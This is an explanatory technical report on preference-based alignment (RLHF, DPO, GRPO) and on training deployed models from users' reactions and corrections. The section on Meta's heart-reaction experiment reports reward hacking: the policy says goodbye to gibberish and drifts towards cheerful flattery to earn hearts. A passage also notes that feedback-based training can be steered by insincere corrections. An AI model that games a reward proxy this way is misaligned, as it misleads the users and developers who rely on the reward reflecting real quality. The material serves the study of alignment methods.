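# Extending preference-based alignment to images and video and to real-time human feedback

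## What is a preference-based alignment pipeline, and what do the two extensions change?

Preference-based alignment trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on people's judgements of which of its outputs are better. The data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the better one. Comparisons are useful when nobody can write a formula for quality but most people can recognise it, as with a helpful explanation or a natural-looking photograph. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements and then scores the outputs of the model being trained, called the policy.

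Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form of preference-based alignment to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language models. Most current methods assume that outputs are text and that paid annotators label them in batches. One extension learns instead from people's reactions while a system is in use, and the other learns preferences over images and video as well as text. Each changes only part of the standard pipeline.

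### The standard pipeline

The pipeline starts with a language model that has already learnt, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The stages that follow have changed little since OpenAI used them for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same sequence. The numbers from InstructGPT still give a fair idea of what the procedure involves.

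Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the model learns to imitate those answers by training to make them more probable. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons, and that models that stop at this stage tend to do worse than those that go on to learn from preferences.

Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, and annotators compare them. In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The annotators prefer an answer that suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline to one that suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 annotators after a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000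 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but those pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the team shuffled them all together. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this. The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a reward model can hardly do much better than that on such labels. The team's model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in its training group and 69.6% of those made by other annotators.

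The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the labels. For a prompt x and two answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5. The gap is 1, so A has a 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual labels as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). With a gap of 1 in favour of A, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

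Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each answer has one underlying value, which people perceive with random error. Under this assumption, disagreement between annotators counts as noise even when they want different things.

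In the last stage the reward model takes the annotators' place. The policy answers fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, without any human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and π₀ is the reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the two probability distributions lie apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A policy that drifts too far may find outputs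 that score well and that no person would like, which is a common form of reward hacking.

The traditional algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO needs a lot of memory because, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it keeps four models loaded: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the remaining reward at each token. Even so, the pipeline worked, and labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

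### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7; with β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000, which shows how much depends on this one setting. Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x), and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) therefore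 cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

with y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. This weighting matters: Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

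*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the scores but drops PPO's value model. The policy produces a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so their relative scores are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the fourth answer more likely and the first two less likely. The scores may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers get the same score. DeepSeek also used GRPO for a large general-purpose model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing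 the model closer to human preferences.

### Offline, online and on-policy data

The original form of DPO is an offline method. It trains on pairs collected beforehand, and the policy generates no outputs during training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the weakness of this approach is that the pairs often come from an older checkpoint or a different model, and the policy's text resembles them less and less as training proceeds. Online methods collect new outputs during training. In an online version of DPO, for instance, the current policy generates several answers, a reward model scores them, the best is paired with the worst, and the DPO loss is applied before the cycle repeats.

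Data are strictly on-policy when the outputs come from the same version of the model that the update is about to change. Online data need not be fully on-policy. Lambert describes a common practice of taking one to four update steps on each batch of outputs. After the first step, the policy already differs from the one that generated the batch, and PPO corrects for this by weighting each output by how much more or less probable it has become under the current policy.

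In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether the model that writes the answers is up to date. They varied the number of training updates between refreshes of that model's weights: one for online training, five to a hundred for what they call semi-online training, and no refresh at all for offline training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from real chats and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's.

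| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| DPO, refresh every update | 83.1% |
| GRPO, refresh every update | 75.2% |

On mathematics problems, offline DPO again did worse than all the other training methods, though by a smaller margin. The other methods had similar scores, and their ranking changed from test to test. Most of the benefit therefore came from using fairly fresh data, and perfectly fresh data added little. However, the experiment used only one starting model, and a reward model made every judgement in the chat training.

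Online training can use new outputs without new human judgements. In the final stage of the InstructGPT pipeline, the reward model scores new outputs from the model being trained, but most of the human comparisons concern outputs of the earlier, supervised model. Learning from people in real time also requires new human judgements during training.

### How quickly a judgement reaches the model

Feedback latency is the time from showing someone an output to the resulting change in the model. It falls roughly into three ranges.

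Feedback on the scale of seconds comes from a person who watches a system act and responds while it is still acting. Kaufmann and colleagues name two well-known methods of this type, TAMER and COACH. TAMER treats the person's signal as an estimate of how good an action is in the long run, and COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than the current policy's average. The deployment loop takes hours. A company gathers users' reactions to a live model, trains on them and releases a new checkpoint, possibly on the same day. Batch labelling takes weeks or months, because somebody has to recruit and instruct annotators, collect comparisons, train the reward model, optimise the policy and test the result before anyone uses it.

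In the slower route, a reward model lets the system learn without waiting for a person and without needing that person there all the time. Kaufmann and colleagues regard both as essential for practicality. Shorter latency keeps the judgements close to what the model currently does, but leaves less time to find and discard bad ones.

Response latency, the time a model takes to answer, is different from the time it takes to learn from feedback. An assistant can answer in half a second and still take three months to reflect a complaint. The survey by Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025) in *RLHF* includes "low latency" alignment methods, but the term there refers to faster decoding and less computation. A method can achieve both without learning any sooner from its users.

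### Images and video as input, as output, or both

"Multimodal" covers three kinds of model, and each changes the pipeline differently. A multimodal understanding model takes images or video as input and answers in text. Only the prompt is new, and the output is still a string of tokens, so the Bradley–Terry formula, the DPO loss and GRPO still apply in principle. Judging the answers is harder, because a fluent answer may describe an object that is not in the picture, and an annotator who reads only the text will miss the error.

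A visual generator produces images or video from a prompt. Its reward model has to assess pictures, and the policy update may also have to change. DPO requires the probability of a whole output, which for text is the product of the token probabilities. Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. The probability of their output can't be calculated as simply, so DPO needs an adapted loss.

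Some models both answer questions about pictures and generate them. Training such a model on preferences in one medium can affect its behaviour in the other. Bradley–Terry also determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a reward score of 3 for a paragraph and a score of 3 for a picture need not mean the same thing.

Sharma and colleagues list multimodal alignment as a gap in earlier surveys because those surveys dealt mainly with text, while models that read video fail in ways that text-only RLHF cannot resolve, such as visual hallucination. They also list latency and cost, which earlier work typically ignored or folded into a single score. Their framing is reasonable, but their survey is a poor source for results, and its reference list even credits the DPO paper to the wrong authors. The multimodal gap is also narrower than they suggest, since *Preference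 Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, by Winata, Zhao and colleagues, reviews all three areas together. Live feedback is partly missing from the surveys because of how they define their scope. Kaufmann and colleagues cover only methods that do not need a person continuously present, so they treat TAMER and COACH as background.

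## What feedback do deployed language models receive, and how can they learn from it?

A language model in daily use steadily receives feedback that nobody commissioned. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, by pressing a thumbs-up, adding a heart or choosing between two answers. With implicit feedback, somebody has to infer satisfaction from behaviour, such as when a developer keeps a suggested line of code or a reader copies an answer. A follow-up message can be explicit feedback, such as "That's wrong", or implicit feedback, such as rephrasing the question, which only suggests that the first answer failed.

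### How often people react, and who they are

Users rarely react explicitly to a model's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta AI chatbot users add a heart to about 0.1% of messages, which they do by holding a finger on the message. Thumb ratings are slightly more common in Cider Chat, Google's programming assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 of the assistant's users for nine weeks, over about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations contained a rating.

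Despite these low rates, most people give feedback occasionally. Of the 526 users surveyed for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 152 had written a comment. It therefore matters what prompts them. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly, so a heart reflects warmth at least as much as usefulness. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that people who rate answers often hold extreme opinions. It also puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3%, but that figure comes from a vendor's blog and deserves little weight.

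Users' behaviour is a far more plentiful source of feedback. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, has more than 10,000 daily users, who each trigger an average of 273 code completions a day. That gives users about 2.7 million chances a day to keep or ignore a suggestion. The code editor Cursor trains on similar signals. Keeping a suggestion shows that it was useful at that moment, but the user may delete it an hour later. Whether a user returns the next week is closer to what a company cares about, but it depends on much more than any one answer.

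People who stop using a product also stop giving feedback. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates the resulting error. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and all of them return, but only 70% of the 40 dissatisfied users do. Satisfaction among the remaining 88 users would be 68%, so the product would appear to have improved because some dissatisfied users left.

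Follow-up messages are more common than ratings and more informative than clicks. The main public source is WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. A derived dataset, WildFeedback, adds labels for satisfaction and dissatisfaction. GPT-4 assigned these labels using criteria it had drawn from conversations with thumbs ratings. Wang and colleagues count 88,920 conversations in the data, of which 12% contain dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. Complaints are probably more common because satisfied users have little reason to write again about the same answer. According to *WildReward* (2026), about 82% of follow-ups convey no explicit feedback on the previous answer.

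### Why silence is not a thumbs-down

When users heart only one message in a thousand, many of the other 999 are still good answers, so a missing heart is not a reliable sign of failure. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but has no reason to copy it. Users who don't react may be dissatisfied, indifferent, in a hurry or content.

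Some kinds of answer also attract more reactions than others. If only satisfied users give hearts, then

P(heart) = P(satisfied) · P(heart, given satisfied).

Suppose that a coding answer satisfies 90% of users, and 1 in 5,000 of those satisfied users adds a heart. A birthday poem satisfies 60%, and 1 in 200 of those adds a heart. The heart rates are 0.018% and 0.3%, so a model that predicts hearts perfectly will score the poem about 17 times as high as the coding answer, even though the coding answer satisfies more users. More data won't fix this, because the model already predicts hearts correctly and the error comes from using hearts to measure satisfaction.

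Statisticians have separate methods for handling unmarked examples and unequal chances of being marked. Positive-unlabelled learning treats unmarked examples as a mixture of good and bad, but it often assumes that every good example was equally likely to be marked. Debiasing methods allow for unequal chances but need explicit labels, including reliable negative ones. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats combining the two approaches as an open problem.

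A single reaction is also harder to learn from than a preference pair. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so anything about the prompt that makes people rate generously or harshly cancels out. When one person gives a heart to an answer and another gives a thumbs-down to an answer to a different question, the difference may come from the people or the questions rather than the answers. Credit assignment, or working out what a piece of feedback refers to, is harder too. Someone who adds a heart after ten turns may be responding to the last message or to the whole conversation.

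Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without pairs. They took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than one trained in the usual way, and the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew. The loss was small, but the conditions favored the method because every answer had a real label that came from a direct comparison. The experiment therefore didn't account for users who don't react, or for differences in how likely a reaction is.

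### Hearts as a reward: Meta's experiment

Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF) is the most fully documented attempt to train a chatbot on its users' reactions. Han and colleagues call heart reactions an implicit signal, but this report counts them as explicit feedback because people give them on purpose. The team chose hearts after comparing how well hearts and thumbs predicted whether new users stayed. Users whose share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful users might both give more hearts and stay longer whatever the chatbot wrote.

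Meta then trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a message will receive a heart. The training data had a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Meta raised the share of examples with hearts from 0.1% to 10%, because at 0.1% a classifier could do well by always predicting "no heart".

This changes the meaning of the classifier's output. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in real traffic and 1 to 9 in the training data, which makes the training odds 111 times as high. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so the shift is ln 111, or about 4.7. If q is the classifier's output and p is the probability in real traffic, then

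log[p/(1 − p)] = log[q/(1 − q)] − 4.7.

An output of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 in the training data but 1 to 111 in real traffic, so the real chance of a heart is about 0.9%. An output of 0.1 corresponds to the ordinary rate of 0.1%. The correction assumes that Meta sampled at random among messages with hearts and among those without. It doesn't change the order of any two answers, but reading the raw score as a probability overstates the chance of a heart by a factor of up to 111.

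Given one message that received a heart and one that didn't, P[Love] scored the first higher 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten successive chatbot models on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when those models went live. This strongly supports using P[Love] to screen new releases. However, none of the ten models had been trained to maximise the score, and a predictor that works on ordinary models can fail on a model that learns to exploit it. P[Love] was also known to be poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

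In the final stage, the team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models: P[Love] and two others trained on annotators' preference pairs, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For every prompt, the policy generated four answers and was trained on the best one, with the usual KL penalty. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on P[Love] varied, producing three versions of the model. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of these versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

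| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 with the moderate model and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1% to 19% for the moderate model and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can contribute many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even assuming independence, the moderate model's gain was only just significant.

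Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. The difference in scores is easier to interpret, since a gap of 0.25 on a single prompt would give the baseline's answer about a 56% chance of beating the aggressive model's. The loss is modest, but it is on the measure that annotators had defined as quality.

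The aggressive model also learnt to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The policy said goodbye even when there had been no pleasant conversation, answering a string of gibberish messages with one goodbye after another. This is a clear example of reward hacking. The reward model had correctly learnt that goodbyes predict hearts, but people gave those hearts because a pleasant conversation was ending, and the policy could raise its reward by saying goodbye without making the conversation pleasant.

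The team saw visible reward hacking only in the aggressive model, but the moderate one seems to show it too. It used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and, like the aggressive model, asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of the team's examples, it answered a greeting by thanking the user for the chat and wishing them a good day. Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. User ratings also contributed to a similar drift towards flattery in a 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would allow a farewell where the user expects one, but they left this for future work.

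### Learning from the user's next message

A heart shows only that a user liked a response, whereas a follow-up message may explain exactly what was wrong with it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on such messages without first turning them into scores. Chatbots can already correct an answer after a user points out the fault. The method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), uses this ability to teach the model to give the corrected kind of answer the first time.

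Call the conversation so far x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. The model first computes the probability of each token of y given x, as it did when writing the answer. It then computes the probabilities again with an addition to the prompt, which quotes o as a future message from the user and instructs the model to use it as a guide. The second set of probabilities shows how the model would have written in hindsight. The training signal for token i is the log-ratio

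A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens of y) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens of y).

If hindsight lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, A_i is −2.3 and the update makes that token less likely. If it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, A_i is +0.4 and the token becomes more likely. A token whose probability stays the same gets no update.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that one word was enough. In hindsight, "YES" is still a good way to begin but the words after it are not, so SDPO penalizes those words. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part. SDPO thus directly addresses the credit assignment problem, without a reward model, labels or a second answer.

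It also handles follow-ups that contain no feedback fairly well. When a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the second request hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so training on it barely changes the model. If the user doesn't reply, there is no training example. Kleine Buening and colleagues started from roughly 20,000 WildFeedback conversations and had to discard about 6,000 that consisted of one question and one answer. This avoids false negatives, but the model learns nothing from people who leave, whether they are satisfied or frustrated.

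The team trained four models on about 50,000 interactions from the other 14,000 conversations and tested each model before and after training. The table shows results for two of them, both from the Qwen3 family. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the hard prompts in ArenaHard cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
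|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random WildChat sample | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The two Olmo3 models gained between 0 and 1.8 points on each test. The only marked decline after training on WildFeedback was Qwen3-4B's fall from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models use hindsight less reliably. They may be right, but Qwen3-4B also made by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, and it was the model on which the team chose the learning rate. Training on the random sample from WildChat, which was not selected for feedback, still raised scores a little on most tests but lowered the score on hard prompts by 0.6 points. Most of these changes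 are small enough that confirming them would require repeated training runs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, so the Qwen and Olmo models learnt from complaints about other models' answers, including some mistakes they would not have made. An exact correction would require the original models' token probabilities, which the logs don't contain, so the team accepts a biased objective instead. The gains did not come from copying the old answers, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. A deployed model that learnt from replies to its own answers would avoid the mismatch.

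The paper tests SDPO as a way of adapting to one person, but only with simulated users. A language model played somebody who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B updated itself after each batch of replies. It beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted. These results are impressive, but the simulated user was instructed to comment on the answer's style every time and to raise nothing else. Real users usually offer no comment, and their tastes are too complex to capture in a short set of instructions. The language model that played the user also judged the comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge a further risk with real people, since SDPO cannot tell a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the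 model towards harmful behaviour.

SDPO takes a comment as a reason to revise an answer, but Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use it as a description of the answer to produce. They object that a single number discards too much information, since a correct but wordy answer and a compact one full of typos might both receive 0.8. They train the policy to reproduce each answer given the prompt and the comment the answer received, so the model learns what kinds of answer go with what kinds of comment. To get a good answer, one puts the desired praise in the prompt, for instance that the code is correct and efficient. The training can use mixed comments without first sorting them into good and bad.

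### DRIFT: complaints as rejected answers

DRIFT, a method from Wang and colleagues, also builds preference pairs from complaints. The rejected answer is a real one that disappointed a user, and the current policy generates the preferred answer from a prompt that includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. DRIFT then trains the policy on these pairs with a round of DPO and repeats the cycle with new samples. Before the first cycle, it briefly trains the policy on 491 natural pairs, in which a user complained about one answer and was happy with the revision.

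DRIFT assumes, without checking, that the fresh answer is usually better, and the paper's mathematical guarantee rests on the same assumption. This lets the method use the most plentiful signal in WildFeedback without a reward model or a stronger model to write good answers. Wang and colleagues compare DRIFT with SPIN and iterative DPO. SPIN treats answers that satisfied users as preferred and the policy's own samples as rejected. In iterative DPO, the policy generates both answers and is given the user's complaint only for the preferred one.

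The choice matters because DPO's update depends on the difference between the two answers' gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights to make each answer more likely. If the answers come to resemble each other, the gradients nearly cancel and the model learns little. Using answers that users complained about in the past keeps the rejected side fixed while the preferred side improves. On WildBench, a test built from difficult WildChat requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 after two rounds of DRIFT on the full data. It fell to 46.2 with iterative DPO and to 37.9 with SPIN, which could use only the roughly 4,000 examples in which users were satisfied. In a longer run, DRIFT peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and slipped to 51.2 in the fifth.

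The headline gains on AlpacaEval are larger, but they shrink after a correction for length.

| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, start | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| After the 491 natural pairs | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| After two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, start | 55.1 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| After the 491 natural pairs | 54.9 | 40.3 | 45.8 |
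| After two rounds of DRIFT | 58.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |

With the correction, most of the smaller model's gain comes from the 491 natural pairs, in which a user first complained and then approved. The larger model ends up scoring slightly lower than it did after training on those pairs. The WildBench gains come from DRIFT, although the 14-billion-parameter model's answers there also became about a fifth longer. The few hundred natural pairs may be more useful than their number suggests.

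It is also doubtful that users' dissatisfaction makes the method work. When Wang and colleagues removed the complaint and the instruction to improve from the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model still reached 51.0 on WildBench. They then applied the same recipe to UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers and no users took part, and gained 1.7 points with the smaller model and 4.2 with the larger one after two rounds. Both results would fit a simpler explanation, which is that the rejected answers are often worse than anything the current policy would write, and moving away from them helps whether or not anybody complained. Training with randomly chosen ChatGPT answers as the rejected ones would help separate the two explanations.

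### Echo: the version that users keep

Programmers who dislike a coding assistant's suggestion usually fix the code without explaining why. The fixed version shows what the assistant should have written. Echo, Tencent's system for CodeBuddy, uses that final version as its training target. Dong and colleagues argue that this works because programmers are responsible for the result and must keep revising the code until it works.

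Finding the user's solution in a stream of keystrokes is hard. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system records the text just before and just after the cursor. As long as both stay in place and the cursor remains between them, the system assumes that the user is still filling the gap. When the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes the text in the gap as the user's solution. This may be several lines longer than a useful suggestion, so a larger language model trims it to one logical step. Further checks discard broken code, passwords and malicious patterns.

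The training data also includes examples with an empty output, for points where the user needed no code. The standard mixture has one empty example for every ten with code. With more of them, the assistant made too few suggestions. The team also reduced the number of very short completions, such as closing brackets, which the model already handled well. Finally, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the cleaned-up solutions, so Echo turns user behaviour into demonstrations and needs no preference pairs.

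Dong and colleagues used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for the main training. They report that the share of suggestions accepted by Tencent Cloud's developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The share of all code that came from the assistant rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by holding back doubtful suggestions, and Echo trains it to do so, which may explain part of the difference. Among external users, acceptance was 25.0% with the older model and 37.6% with the Echo model, and the share of code written by the assistant rose from 36.1% to 40.6%. These gains among external users make it unlikely that the model merely learnt the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

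These are the company's own production figures, and the team kept changing the pipeline over the five months, so the series doesn't isolate the effect of the users' corrections. A separate test on Python code provides more direct evidence. As the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000, the model's output came closer to reference solutions, with some irregularities and no sign of levelling off.

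The code users end up with isn't always good. Dong and colleagues worry about "compromises", quick fixes that users leave in place because they work for now. Accepted suggestions also become part of the final version, so the model sometimes trains on its own output, approved by a programmer who may only have glanced at it. On tasks that take days, it is hard to tell which suggestion led to which part of the result. The method also depends on users having to repair a bad answer before they can move on, whereas someone who gets a poor explanation from a chatbot can close the window without correcting it.

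## How long does it take for users' feedback to change the model?

Tencent's developers accepted more of Echo's suggestions as Dong and colleagues retrained it over five months. Cursor, which makes a rival code editor, claims to turn users' reactions into a new checkpoint within hours. It has published unusually detailed accounts of two such systems, although its figures are self-reported and unaudited.

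### The parts of feedback latency

Before feedback can change a model, a user has to react, the app has to log the reaction, and software has to convert the log into a reward. The company then waits until it has enough rewards for a useful batch, computes new weights, tests them and copies them to the servers that answer users. Speeding up one stage shortens the total delay by at most the time that stage took.

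The user's own response can take seconds or hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a code suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that users of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, respond to a suggested edit within an hour. A person's reaction delay of a second or so hardly matters on these timescales, but it does matter for systems that learn while they act.

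Copying new weights can be quick. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor sends them to clusters in the United States and Europe after every training step. Cursor sends only the changes, which compress to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters. It built this system for training in simulated coding sessions, but the same method should work for a live product. It is harder to shorten the time spent waiting for users, filling a batch and testing the result.

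A single reaction can take less than a full cycle to change the model, depending on when the user gives it. If a company collects feedback for two hours and spends three hours on the rest of the cycle, feedback from the first minute of collection takes about five hours to change the model, and feedback from the last minute takes about three. Each update is also small, so users may notice no difference even after their feedback has changed the model.

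### Why old data misleads the update

Cursor has a mathematical reason to hurry. Both of its systems use a policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. The model tries actions with some randomness, and the update makes each action more likely or less likely according to its reward. If s is the situation (here, the state of the user's code), a is the action and R is the reward, the direction of the update is

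∇J = average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s), with a sampled from π.

The last condition is the important one. Jain (2025) points out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that after a single update, the company has samples only from the previous policy.

A small example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the model can offer suggestion A, with an average reward of 0.35, or suggestion B, with an average reward of 0.15. The old checkpoint offered each half the time, and the current one offers A 90% of the time. For the log-odds of A, the gradient of log π is 0.1 when the model offers A and −0.9 when it offers B. The average update is therefore

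- with fresh samples, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.15 = +0.018
- with old samples, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.15 = −0.050.

The old samples push the model towards B, the worse suggestion, because B's reward is positive and B appears five times as often in the old data as it would in fresh data. Subtracting the average reward first, as many methods do, would correct the update's sign in this example, but the update would still be nearly three times too large.

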